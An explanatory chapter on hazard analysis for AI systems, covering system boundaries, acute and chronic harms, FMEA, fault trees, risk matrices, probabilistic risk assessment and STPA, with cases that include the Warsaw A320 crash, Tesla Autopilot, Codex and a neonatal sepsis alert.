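# Hazard analysis for AI systems: acute harms, chronic harms and the choice of system boundary

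## Losses, hazards and system boundaries: the basic concepts

Hazard analysis identifies the conditions under which a system can cause harm, before the harm occurs. Engineers use it on aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear power stations, and researchers now also apply it to AI systems, from driver assistance in cars to the language models behind chatbots. Analysts who use Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) or fault trees look for parts that stop working, while those who use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) look for ways people and software can lose control of a process. These methods share a small vocabulary, which needs some care because AI researchers and safety engineers often use the same words for different things.

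### Loss, hazard, boundary, risk

A *loss* is an outcome that stakeholders want to prevent. When a builder repairs the roof of a terraced house, losses could include a worker's death, an injury to somebody on the pavement or a dented car. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook for safety engineers, let stakeholders decide what counts as a loss, so pollution, leaked personal data or a damaged reputation can also qualify. *Harm* is a narrower term for what people suffer. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a paper on how developers evaluate AI systems against ethical principles, borrows a definition of harm as "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's use in the world.

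A *hazard* is a system state that can lead to a loss under certain surrounding conditions. An open roof edge with somebody working beside it is a hazard even if nobody falls. A loss also requires some other adverse condition, such as a gust of wind or a patch of wet moss. Leveson and Thomas add that a hazard should be a state the system can avoid and still do its job. "Aircraft in flight" therefore does not count as a hazard, although it can end in a crash, because an airline has to fly its aircraft.

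The *system* is a set of components that act together towards some goal, in this case the builder, the crew, the ladders, the scaffold and this roof. The *environment* is whatever lies outside the system and can still affect it, such as the weather, the street and the roof next door. The *system boundary* is the line between the two, and Leveson and Thomas advise engineers to draw it around the parts over which they have some control. The builder can fence the edge of this roof but not the neighbour's, although a loose tile sliding off the neighbour's roof could kill the same worker. The analysis therefore lists the open edge as a hazard and the loose tile as a condition in the environment. The tile still matters to the analysis because the builder, who cannot remove it, can hand out helmets or keep the crew away from that side. Leveson and Thomas's handbook gives the example of a nuclear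 power station, whose engineers can prevent a release of radioactive material but cannot control the direction of the wind and may have no say in where the nearest city is.

Analysts choose where to draw a system's boundary, and two competent analysts can draw it differently without either getting a fact wrong. An airline sees an airport as check-in desks, ramps and taxiways, while the shopkeepers inside see it as shops and customers. With AI the range of choice is wide. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, use "AI system" for the models, data pipelines and user interfaces together with the review practices, procurement decisions and incentives of the organisations involved. That makes it a *sociotechnical system*, which consists of technology and the people, organisations and rules involved in building, running and using it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to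 Loss of Control Risk* (2026) also treats an AI developer as a sociotechnical system, but places the boundary at the edge of the company, because it deals with models that the company runs internally, with access to its own code and infrastructure. That boundary suits its purpose but would be a poor choice for a study of what a chatbot does to the company's customers, because every customer would be part of the environment.

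*Risk* is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives an example that distinguishes risk from hazard. The hazard is that a language model produces biased text that disproportionately harms or benefits different groups. The risk combines that hazard with a severity ("critical") and a likelihood (a probability between 0.001 and 0.1).

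Usage varies more than these definitions suggest. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that their most advanced AI systems are safe, defines a hazard as any potential source of harm, which covers both the neighbour's tile and the open edge. It adds that people who work on AI have not settled which hazards to look for. For instance, they agree that giving an AI system the wrong goal is a hazard, but not on whether it is one only when the system is also superintelligent and scheming. *Measuring What Matters* describes a hazard as a condition in which some measurable attribute departs from its expected range. This suits test designers, but it fits poorly with Leveson and Thomas's warning in the handbook not to define hazards as deviations from a specification, because the specification may itself be wrong.

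### Safety and reliability

A *failure* occurs when a component does not do what it was specified to do. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) shows why the specification matters. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. *Reliability* is the probability that something keeps meeting its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. *Safety* is the absence of unacceptable losses. High reliability does not guarantee safety, though it is natural to assume that it does.

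The crash of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 is good evidence that it will not. Poland's Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, in its *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), reconstructed the landing second by second from the flight recorders. The aircraft's software kept the thrust reversers, which turn engine thrust forwards to slow the aircraft, locked until the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs had compressed. It kept the ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wing to destroy its lift, locked until either both shock absorbers had compressed or the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The lock on the reversers stops a pilot from opening them by mistake in the air, which would be dangerous.

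The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so they approached about 20 knots fast, and they banked to the right against the crosswind. The right leg touched down 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway, but the left leg did not register as down until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. During those seconds the wing was still carrying much of the aircraft's weight, so the left shock absorber did not compress enough to unlock the spoilers, which would have put that weight onto the wheels. The pilots could not override the lock. The remaining 1,275 metres of wet runway were too short, and the aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died.

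The commission found that the aircraft was serviceable, though three of its four main tyres were well worn, and the braking logic did exactly what its designers had specified. The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, with the design of the braking system as a further influence. The pilots landed with a tailwind of about 18 knots, against a limit of 10, when they could still have gone around. If pilots count as components, then a component departed from its specification. But none of the equipment was broken, and making each part more reliable would have changed nothing, since a more reliable lock would have held the reversers shut just as firmly. The commission advised the manufacturer to look into an emergency override, which would change the design and partly bring back the hazard that the lock was meant to prevent.

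Engineers describe safety as an *emergent property*, one that comes from how the parts interact and can't be found by examining each part separately. The lock was harmless in an ordinary landing but became dangerous in combination with a banked touchdown, extra speed, standing water and an embankment 90 metres past the end of the runway. Kroll and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. A model's benchmark score, whether for bias, robustness or alignment, is a property of one component. They regard good scores as necessary, but a good score does not establish that a deployed system containing the model is safe.

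*Engineering a Safer World* concludes that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". A chemical plant that makes its product without interruption while leaking toxic material into the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe. An operator who breaks a procedure to avert an accident is unreliable but safe.

Whether a component failed can also depend on which specification it is judged against. Leveson and Thomas list the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that disappeared in December 1999, as an accident without a component failure. Sensors in its legs gave a false signal as the legs unfolded, and the software registered a touchdown and shut off the engines some 40 metres above the ground. The software's written requirements had not mentioned false signals. The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), from the laboratory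 that managed the mission, gives the same probable cause but states that the software "did not behave in the manner intended". Both descriptions can be right, because the written requirements left out part of what the engineers intended.

### Safety and the designer's intent

A fuller statement of what the engineers wanted might have saved the lander. In other cases, what the engineers wanted is itself the problem. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled them, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to clear the decks.

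Khlaaf uses an automated car to distinguish system requirements from safety requirements. A *system requirement* states what the system must do to satisfy the people who want it, for example that the car must get into the appropriate lane for its next turn. A *safety requirement* for the same manoeuvre is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make any other road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared (about 7 kilometres per hour each second). A car that cuts across a motorcyclist to reach its exit has met the system requirement but broken the safety requirement. An engineer could check the system requirement by observing only the car, but checking the safety requirement means observing everyone near it too.

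Khlaaf objects to equating safety with *value alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act on human values and goals. In Khlaaf's view, alignment is one more system requirement, because it describes what somebody wants the system to do, and developers who treat it as the whole of safety avoid asking whom the system harms when it works as intended. An alignment researcher could reply that human values already include not endangering motorcyclists, so a fully aligned car would meet both requirements. That holds only if "values" covers everything that anyone affected would want, and no developer has such a specification. Khlaaf's argument also applies to developers with good intentions, who still have to assess the risks because systems this large and complex can go wrong in ways that nobody has listed.

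The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has twice had to consider the distinction in the case of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver assistance system that steers and controls speed. On 7 May 2016 a Model S running on Autopilot hit a lorry that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the car's driver died. NHTSA (2017) found no defect in Autopilot or in the car's automatic emergency braking, and no incident in which they "did not perform as designed". The manufacturer had designed the braking for rear-end collisions. Its camera system classified vehicles using a large set of images of their rear ends, and it could not be expected to recognise the side of a trailer. Autopilot required the driver's full and continual attention. The manual told owners to use its steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let them switch it on anywhere.

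In a later investigation, NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part, and Tesla recalled every vehicle equipped with Autopilot because the controls against misuse were insufficient. More crashes had occurred by then, which explains some of the change in the agency's finding. But the first finding had also assumed an attentive driver, as the design did, and the later investigation moved the system boundary to include how drivers actually behave.

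### Acute and chronic harm

*Acute harm* follows an event that somebody can date and investigate. Investigators know the day of the Florida crash, for example, and the car's data show that the driver's last recorded action came less than two minutes before the impact.

*Chronic harm* builds up through repeated or continuous exposure to a system, with no single event that accounts for it. Kroll and colleagues cite a model for allocating care to high-risk patients in the United States, which estimated how ill each patient was from their healthcare costs. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs.

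The developers of that model had worried explicitly about bias but did not notice that their choice of stand-in concealed it, and there was no crash to alert them. The standard definitions are not much help here, because several of them assume an event. *Engineering a Safer World* defines an accident as an event, and *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI incident the same way, although it also counts an ongoing episode as a single incident.

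Their study gives some idea of how much a boundary can exclude. For 1,901 AI incidents, they checked whether the companies involved had disclosed that type of risk in their filings with the US securities regulator. The filings covered the risk type of 67% of system failures, but of only 2% of what the study calls social system harms, such as damage to the information ecosystem or to democratic processes. Alphabet's filings, for example, covered the kind of harm done when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the kind done when changes to Google's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish media outlets by 60–80%. A securities filing is not a hazard analysis, but it also has a boundary, because the law requires it to include only what matters to investors. The harms outside that boundary are disproportionately social. Safety engineers draw their boundaries on other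 grounds, usually around what the designers can control, but it is still worth asking which harms an analysis can reveal given its boundary.

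## Analysing component failures and probabilities

Safety engineers developed their oldest techniques for machines. They list a machine's parts, trace what happens if each part fails and, if they have enough failure data, estimate how often it will fail. Engineers can still use these techniques to find faults in systems that contain AI, but the probabilities are harder to trust because they depend on assumptions that fit mechanical parts, such as valves, better than neural networks.

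For example, a hospital might use a model to look for bleeding in brain scans and have a radiologist read every scan as well. If either one raises an alarm, the hospital keeps the patient in for treatment. All the figures for this hospital are illustrative.

### Failure Modes and Effects Analysis

For each part of a system, an engineer doing an FMEA writes down a *failure mode* (a way the part can stop doing its job), its cause, and its effects, first on neighbouring parts and then on the whole system. In the hospital's system, the network link that carries scans to the model could drop some of the images (the failure mode) because a disk is full (the cause). The model would then examine an incomplete scan, and a patient with a bleed could go home untreated (the effects).

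The team then gives each row three scores, usually from 1 to 10. *Severity* is how bad the effect would be, *occurrence* is how often the cause is likely to arise, and *detection* is how hard it would be to notice the failure in time. Multiplying the three gives a *risk priority number*. Dropped images might score 9 × 3 × 8 = 216. A blank screen might score 5 × 5 × 1 = 25, with a 1 for detection because the staff would notice it at once. The team would therefore fix the link first.

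Multiplying the scores needs some caution, because they are only ranks and a severity of 8 isn't twice as bad as a 4. A rare failure that could kill somebody (10 × 2 × 5) has the same product, 100, as a common nuisance (4 × 5 × 5). A sensible team looks at every high-severity row, whatever its product.

FMEA also takes one failure at a time, which makes it easy to overlook a loss that needs two failures together.

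### Fault trees and the independence assumption

A *fault tree* runs in the opposite direction. The engineer starts from the unwanted event and works down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Where several events meet at an *OR gate*, any one of them is enough to cause the event above. At an *AND gate*, all of them have to happen. The hospital's tree looks like this:

- A patient with a bleed goes home untreated, because either (OR)
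  - an alarm gets lost on its way to the ward (1 in 2,000), or
  - nobody raises an alarm, because both (AND)
    - the model misses the bleed (1 in 100), and
    - the radiologist misses it (1 in 10).

Suppose the two readers' mistakes are *independent*, so that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other. The engineer can then multiply the probabilities at the AND gate: 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000. At an OR gate, small probabilities roughly add up, so the chance that a patient with a bleed goes home is about 1.5 in 1,000.

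But a radiologist who can see the model's verdict may look less hard at a scan the model has passed. The general rule for an AND gate allows for this:

P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(radiologist misses, given that the model missed)

If the radiologist misses 60% of the bleeds that the model missed, both miss 6 in 1,000, and the figure at the top of the tree rises to about 6.5 in 1,000. The tree's structure and the model's miss rate are unchanged, so the whole increase comes from the last factor, the probability that the radiologist misses a bleed the model has missed. That probability could in principle lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the joint figure could lie anywhere between 0 and 10 in 1,000. Buying a better model would not make up for the increase. A model that missed only 1 bleed in 200 would bring the joint figure down to 3 in 1,000, which is still three times the figure calculated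 for the worse model by assuming independence.

An audit of the radiologist alone could even be misleading. Suppose the radiologist now misses only 2% of the bleeds that the model flags, because the flag shows where to look. The radiologist's overall miss rate falls from 10% to about 2.6%, which looks like a great improvement, even though the number of bleeds that both miss is six times what it would be if they read independently.

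The radiologist and the model can fail on the same scan because the radiologist relies on the model, or because the scan is blurred or the bleed is tiny, which makes it hard for any reader. Having the radiologist read each scan before seeing the model's output would address the first cause but not the second. Measuring the remaining dependence takes much more work than assuming independence, because the hospital has to examine bleeds that the model missed and needs about 10,000 patients with bleeds to collect 100 of those.

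The same worry applies outside hospitals. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) listed over-reliance among the hazards of a model that writes software. Developers who trust the model too much could overlook safety-relevant details they would have noticed when working by hand, which they call "falling asleep at the wheel". The paper does not measure how often this happens, but that measurement is needed for a fault tree that includes a human reviewer.

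### The risk matrix

A fault tree gives the probability of an event but not its severity. Engineers commonly combine the two in a *risk matrix*. The US Department of Defense (2012) set out an influential one in MIL-STD-882E, its system safety standard. The details here come from the 2012 text, though GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists an amended version from September 2023 as current.

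The standard has four severity categories. A *catastrophic* mishap could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. A *critical* one could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. *Marginal* covers injuries that make someone miss at least a day of work, and *negligible* covers anything less. Probability levels run from *frequent* to *improbable*, which generally means less than one in a million. A separate level covers hazards that engineers have eliminated, and training or warnings cannot move a hazard to that level.

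| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A matrix makes it easy to compare unlike hazards, but it is coarse. If the hospital sees 500 patients with bleeds a year, the fault tree that assumes independent failures predicts that three will go home untreated over four years, and the one that assumes dependent failures predicts thirteen. An untreated bleed can kill, so both results belong in the catastrophic column, and both are likely to be rated High.

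Probability also depends on whether events are counted for a single item or a whole fleet, and the standard describes each probability level both ways. An event that is unlikely in the life of one aircraft may be expected across the fleet. With AI the difference can be enormous. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in ten million conversations, any one user is very unlikely to receive one, but at 100 million conversations a day it gives ten on average.

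The standard also ranks remedies. Engineers should remove the hazard by design if they can, and otherwise reduce it by design, then add safety devices, then warnings, and finally procedures and training. For catastrophic and critical hazards, they should avoid relying only on procedures and training, such as a memo telling radiologists not to trust the model too much.

The Department of Defense does not use the probability scale for software. It calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine, and rules out estimating it from historical data. Analysts instead combine severity with the software's degree of control. A program that can act on dangerous equipment before anyone can intervene ranks highest, and one that only informs an operator ranks much lower. The resulting index determines how much checking the program needs and is not a measure of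 risk. At the highest level, the checking consists of analysing the requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as testing in depth.

### Random and systematic failures

Inspecting the code of the hospital's model would reveal little about which bleeds it misses, for reasons Khlaaf gives in arguing against using hardware techniques to assess AI. Nobody can predict when a particular bearing will wear out, but a manufacturer that has run thousands of them knows the average time between failures. Software doesn't wear out. Khlaaf's example of a software failure is a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly use the same variable at the same time. The mistake is in the design from the start and causes a failure whenever the timing recurs. Engineers call such failures *systematic*, and only a change to the design or something similar removes them.

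The difference matters for redundancy. A second bearing can take over when the first one breaks, but a second copy of a program contains the same mistake. If the hospital replaced its radiologist with another copy of the model, the two copies would miss mostly the same bleeds, so the failure probability after the AND gate would be almost as high as for one copy alone.

Engineers who build conventional safety-critical software have a partial answer, which is to set a limit on how often a safety function may fail when needed and use stricter development methods where the limit is lower. This assumes that how they design and build a program determines what it does. Khlaaf argues that this assumption fails for machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. A team can follow every rule of good software engineering and still train a model that misses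 small bleeds.

The hospital can measure the model's miss rate by testing it on enough scans with known diagnoses. A measured rate of 1 in 100 is as valid as a bearing's failure rate, but it describes the model on those scans and may not hold for other patients. A bearing's failure rate also varies with load and temperature, and its manufacturer knows to test for both. Nobody has a full list of the ways in which next year's scans could differ from this year's. An average can also hide large differences between groups of patients. If the model misses 0.5% of bleeds in 95% of patients and 10.5% in the other 5%, its overall miss rate is still 1 in 100. Khlaaf describes a hazard of this kind, a skin cancer classifier that is more likely to miss cancers on darker skin because its training data did not adequately represent some groups.

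FMEA has the same problem in the cause column. An analyst can easily enter "misses a bleed" as a failure of the hospital's model, but will struggle to fill in the cause. Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023) discuss a similar case in *AI Hazard Management*, in which standard object detectors recognise light-skinned pedestrians better than dark-skinned ones. The cause could lie in how the training images were collected or prepared, the function that the model learned to minimise, or the measure used to evaluate it. They therefore prefer to start from a list of known problems, such as overfitting (when a model fits its training data too closely) and data that drift away from what the model learned on. For each problem, they record the stage of development at which it arises and whether a team can treat it by technical means alone. Such a list reminds a team of known problems, but it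 can't include those that nobody has met yet.

Khlaaf recommends keeping the hardware techniques as one layer of a wider assessment. They suit physical components and control equipment, and an AI system has plenty of ordinary parts that can fail in ordinary ways. In Khlaaf's example, a calculation in a self-driving car produces an invalid value, which reaches the speed limit setting and makes the car accelerate uncontrollably. An engineer who checks what happens when each value in the software is missing or invalid has a good chance of finding that fault. Fault trees are useful even without probabilities, because they show where one part's failure is enough to make the system fail and where two parts would have to fail separately. For harms that come from interactions between parts, Khlaaf recommends adding other techniques, such as STPA.

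### The 2022 analysis of a code-writing model

Khlaaf and colleagues at OpenAI produced an early example of a risk matrix adapted to a language model. They analysed Codex, which wrote computer code. Engineers usually know roughly what a system can do before they assess its risks, but nobody knew this for Codex, so the team tested it first. Codex handled tasks that involved two or three related variables, struggled with four or more, and failed to write correct programs whose parts run at the same time.

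The team kept the military standard's four levels but widened what they cover, because a language model can do damage without breaking anything:

- *Catastrophic*: death, permanent total disability, "direct harm", loss of the system, or irreversible and significant environmental damage.
- *Critical*: permanent partial disability; injuries, incitement, manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination that may put several people in hospital; serious errors affecting many people; or significant but reversible environmental damage.
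- *Major*: injury or serious error affecting a few people, or moderate and reversible environmental damage.
- *Minor*: injury or error with no long-term harm, or minimal environmental damage.

Read literally, the top level oddly ranks one cruel message with a death, because the paper's definition of direct harm includes abusive text that makes somebody suffer.

Each hazard received a severity from 1 to 4 and a likelihood from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The team had no failure rates and used verbal levels, guided by the capability tests. Three of its sample entries show the method at work:

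| Hazard | Before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious groups use the model to help build weapons or aerospace systems | 1E: acceptable with management review | 3E: acceptable with management review |
| The model writes code that encodes bias against some groups | 2B: unacceptable, stop operations | 2C: upper management decides |
| The model continues faulty code with more faulty code | 2B: unacceptable, stop operations | 2C: upper management decides |

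For bias and faulty code, lowering the likelihood rating one step, from "probable" to "occasional", changed the decision from stopping to possibly carrying on, though the scale was not based on measurements. For weapons, the controls included a limit on how much people could use the model, and they lowered the severity rating rather than the likelihood rating. It is hard to see why a usage limit would make a finished weapon less deadly.

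That entry has a low likelihood rating because in 2022 Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks. Coding models have since gone far beyond that, so the rating doesn't apply to current ones. The paper anticipated this and called for continued testing as the model advanced.

The team also listed hazards well beyond component failures, including lost programming jobs and the concentration of economic power. Khlaaf later criticised the paper's hazard categories as too general for analysts to find hazards systematically, and proposed first stating the conditions in which a system is meant to work.

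### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Nuclear and aerospace engineers use *probabilistic risk assessment* to estimate how likely a disaster is from failure data, fault trees and expert judgement. For a nuclear power station, they trace the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core and calculate the probability of each. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns this method into a procedure for general-purpose AI systems, with a spreadsheet to guide assessors.

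Assessors start from the system's capabilities, knowledge, access and the areas of life it could affect, rather than from a list of parts, because nobody can divide a neural network into components with known failure rates. They take one aspect at a time, suppose that it is as strong as it could plausibly be while the others stay fixed, and consider what harm becomes possible. They look for harm from incompetence, when the system fails at something people want, and from competence, when it succeeds at something they don't want. Because nothing has failed in the second case, an FMEA would tend to miss it.

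The assessors then write each scenario as a chain of events and rate its severity and likelihood. Severity has six levels. The lowest starts at one death or $10 million of damage, and the later ones start at 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with equivalents for other kinds of harm. The military standard puts all of these in one category. Likelihood comes in bands that are mostly a factor of ten wide, and assessors estimate it for a stated period, such as one year or five. To reach a figure for a whole scenario, they break it into steps:

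P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given the misuse)

Because each factor is conditional on the step before, the formula does not assume independence. However, someone must still estimate the conditional probabilities, and errors in them multiply. For example, estimates of 20%, 10% and 1% give 1 in 5,000. If each should have been three times higher, the true figure is about 1 in 185, and if each should have been three times lower, it is 1 in 135,000. The wide bands absorb only some of this error. For a disaster that kills at least 40,000 people, the risk level in the framework's final table, which runs from 0 to 9, would be 6 at the higher probability and 4 at the lower.

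That table gives great weight to extreme outcomes. It ranks a chance of between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million of killing 500 million people above a greater than 1 in 10 chance of killing 20. This ranking is consistent with the expected deaths, which are five for the first risk and two for the second at the lowest probability in each band.

Engineers who assess a rocket can usually stop at the explosion and its immediate surroundings. Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors of AI systems to also follow harm through society, and they provide terms for how it spreads or grows. In one of their examples, a medical system makes slightly biased diagnoses. The small harms accumulate with use, other healthcare providers adopt similar models with the same bias, and medical practice adapts until it relies on them. Assessors can work forward from the model or use a fault tree to work backward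 from the harm.

The spread of similar models creates the hospital's independence problem on a larger scale. A second opinion from another hospital protects a patient less if both hospitals use the same model.

### Estimates without failure rates

The Department of Defense generally prefers measured frequencies where they exist and accepts verbal descriptions where they don't. Wisakanto and colleagues allow a wider range of evidence. If testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that figure can inform the estimate for one step of a misuse scenario, once assessors have considered how closely the test resembles real use. It measures how often the filter fails against a determined tester, not how many people will try to get past it. Assessors can also give a scenario a low likelihood because the system lacks a skill the scenario requires, much as the Codex team did with weapons. For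 steps that involve society, assessors mostly have to rely on expert judgement informed by historical parallels and social science, so the estimates are weakest for the harms that set this framework apart from a conventional risk assessment.

When assessors in a team disagree widely, they compare their reasons and revise their estimates. The team then takes the highest estimate that remains well justified. The summary reports only the highest risk level for each group of aspects, so ten moderate risks look the same as one, although a separate table counts them. Both choices are reasonable for a warning system that should not miss a disaster, but they make the results a poor guide to total expected harm, because the first pushes estimates upward and the second leaves out the number of risks.

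The framework also has a short track record. In 2025 the spreadsheet was an early version in initial user testing, and its developers were still planning to publish case studies. They acknowledge that assessors may reach different figures, and that estimates for events that have never happened are very hard to validate. They therefore require assessors to write down the evidence and assumptions behind each number. In the hospital's case, the assessor would have to write down why the radiologist is expected to miss only 1 in 10 of the bleeds that the model missed, and a reviewer could ask to see the scans.

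## Analysing control: STPA step by step

An engineer who wants radiologists to catch more of the bleeds that a model misses needs to know what they see, what they infer when the model flags nothing, and what they can still do about a missed bleed. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working this out, and it treats people, organisations and software in the same way.

STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s. According to STAMP, accidents happen because control over a system is inadequate. A broken part can make control inadequate, so STAMP covers the accidents that fault trees and FMEA deal with, but it also covers accidents like the one at Warsaw, where the equipment worked.

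### The control loop

A *controller* is a person, organisation or program that acts on a *controlled process* to keep it within limits. Each thing it does to the process is a *control action*, and the information it gets back is *feedback*. The controller uses feedback to build a *process model*, its representation of the state of the process, and then chooses an action by some rule or habit, which engineers call its *control algorithm*. The process model can be a person's mental model or a program's stored data.

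In these terms, the braking software at Warsaw was a controller with a wrong process model, because its feedback matched an aircraft in flight. The pilots, also controllers, had a correct process model but no control action that would override the lock.

Missing feedback can cause problems even when the controller is competent. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator's software left out the dip, so pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. The best solution was to add the dip, rather than buy stronger pedals or lecture the pilots.

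Most systems contain many loops, one above another. Air traffic controllers instruct pilots, pilots set the aircraft's automation, and the automation moves the brakes and control surfaces. The pilots therefore control the automation and are also part of the process that air traffic control manages. In such a hierarchy, control means having authority, which doesn't guarantee obedience. A pilot may refuse an instruction in order to keep the aircraft safe, so an analyst has to consider what happens if the pilot obeys and if the pilot doesn't.

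### The sepsis alert

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems and used the experience to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). One system is an alert for late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection that premature babies can catch from their surroundings after the first week of life. Sepsis accounts for 13% of deaths among newborns worldwide, and even in rich countries 39% of cases end in death or significant disability.

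Doctors find sepsis in babies hard to catch in time. The signs resemble those of other conditions, and laboratory tests such as a blood culture tend to reveal the infection only when it is well advanced. Doctors therefore often prescribe antibiotics on suspicion, which has side effects. A hospital in the Netherlands was developing a linear regression model, which adds up weighted measurements, to estimate a baby's risk of sepsis before any doctor suspects it. An alarm would prompt the doctor to test and treat earlier.

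When Rismani and colleagues analysed the alert, the hospital was running it in *shadow mode*, making predictions that doctors did not use. The researchers worked from published articles, conversations with two people who had helped to build the alert, and a simulation of clinical use. The death traced below is therefore hypothetical.

### Step 1: losses, hazards and the boundary

The analyst first lists the losses. For the sepsis alert, these are a baby's death or injury, wasted time, damage to the doctors' or the hospital's reputation, a breach of the baby's privacy, and poor-quality care or technology.

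Next come the system boundary and the hazards inside it. Rismani and colleagues drew three boundaries, around data collection, model development and clinical use, and analysed each in turn. Within clinical use they found three hazards:

- H1: The doctor misunderstands the model's output.
- H2: The doctor wrongly diagnoses sepsis and prescribes antibiotics.
- H3: The doctor diagnoses sepsis too late.

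H1 fits the handbook's rules badly. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to list causes as hazards, and give "operator is distracted" as an example of the mistake. A doctor who misreads the output but treats the baby correctly has not put the baby in danger. Even H3 would be better if it didn't mention the doctor. "A baby with sepsis goes without treatment" describes the same danger and also leads an analyst to consider other causes, such as a laboratory losing the blood sample.

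The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a *constraint*, a condition the system must meet. Inverting H3 gives the constraint that babies with sepsis must be diagnosed in time for treatment to work. A second kind of constraint limits the damage if the hazard occurs anyway. For H3, staff must be able to notice a late diagnosis and respond at once. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* includes both kinds of constraint for AI developers. Their safeguards must match a model's actual capabilities, and they must detect and correct any mismatch.

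### Step 2: the control diagram

In the second step, the analyst draws the controllers and what they control, with the greatest authority at the top. Arrows pointing down are control actions and arrows pointing up are feedback. The diagram shows which commands and information can pass between these parts, so it leaves out cables, screens and the layout of the ward.

Drawing it for the sepsis alert raises an awkward question about whether the alert belongs above or below the doctor. Rismani and colleagues found that this depends on the hospital's rules, and they drew two diagrams:

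| | Doctors may use the alert | Doctors must use the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Highest controller | The doctor | The alert |
| What an alarm is | Feedback to the doctor | A control action on the doctor |
| Control actions | Ordering a blood culture; diagnosing and prescribing | The same two, and raising an alarm |

The model is the same in both columns, but its role differs. PHASE tells analysts to expect such changes and to draw a diagram for each setting, because an AI system that officially only gives advice can in practice determine what people do.

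Leveson and Thomas are less strict about who controls whom. They write that an analyst who mistakenly draws a control action as feedback will usually find the same problems anyway. A missing alarm is an unsafe control action in one diagram and missing feedback in the other, and the analyst has to examine both kinds of problem. Leveson and Thomas are probably right about finding problems, but the choice of diagram still affects the remedy. If doctors may ignore alarms, the hospital can train them to question doubtful ones. If doctors must act on every alarm, that training achieves nothing, and the hospital has to change the model or the rule. Because somebody made that rule, a fuller diagram would put the hospital's management above both the alarm and the doctor.

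Rismani and colleagues left nurses and parents out of both diagrams for simplicity, though they thought both groups would probably be involved. This omission affects the later steps, because an analyst who works from these diagrams will not ask what happens if a nurse silences an alarm, or if a parent notices that something is wrong and nobody listens.

### Step 3: unsafe control actions

An *unsafe control action* leads to a hazard in a particular context. Ordering a blood culture is usually harmless and often essential, so the analyst has to state when it would be unsafe, or when leaving it out would be. Leveson and Thomas give four ways in which this can happen:

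1. The controller does not give the control action.
2. The controller gives it.
3. The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The controller stops it too soon or applies it for too long.

They call the four provably complete, although the second includes actions that are too strong, too weak or in the wrong direction. The fourth applies only to actions that last for some time.

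Rismani and colleagues found twelve unsafe control actions in the clinical use of the alert. The table below follows their analysis for the first three ways and adds examples for the fourth:

| | Doctor orders a blood culture | Doctor prescribes antibiotics | System raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | A baby with sepsis has no test | A baby with sepsis gets no treatment | The risk is high and no alarm sounds |
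| Given | A healthy baby has a needless test | A baby without sepsis gets antibiotics | The risk is low and an alarm sounds |
| Wrong time or order | The test comes after the illness has advanced | Treatment starts late, or before there is enough evidence | The alarm sounds after the illness has advanced |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Does not apply | The course ends before the infection clears, or continues after tests rule it out | The alarm stops before anyone notices it |

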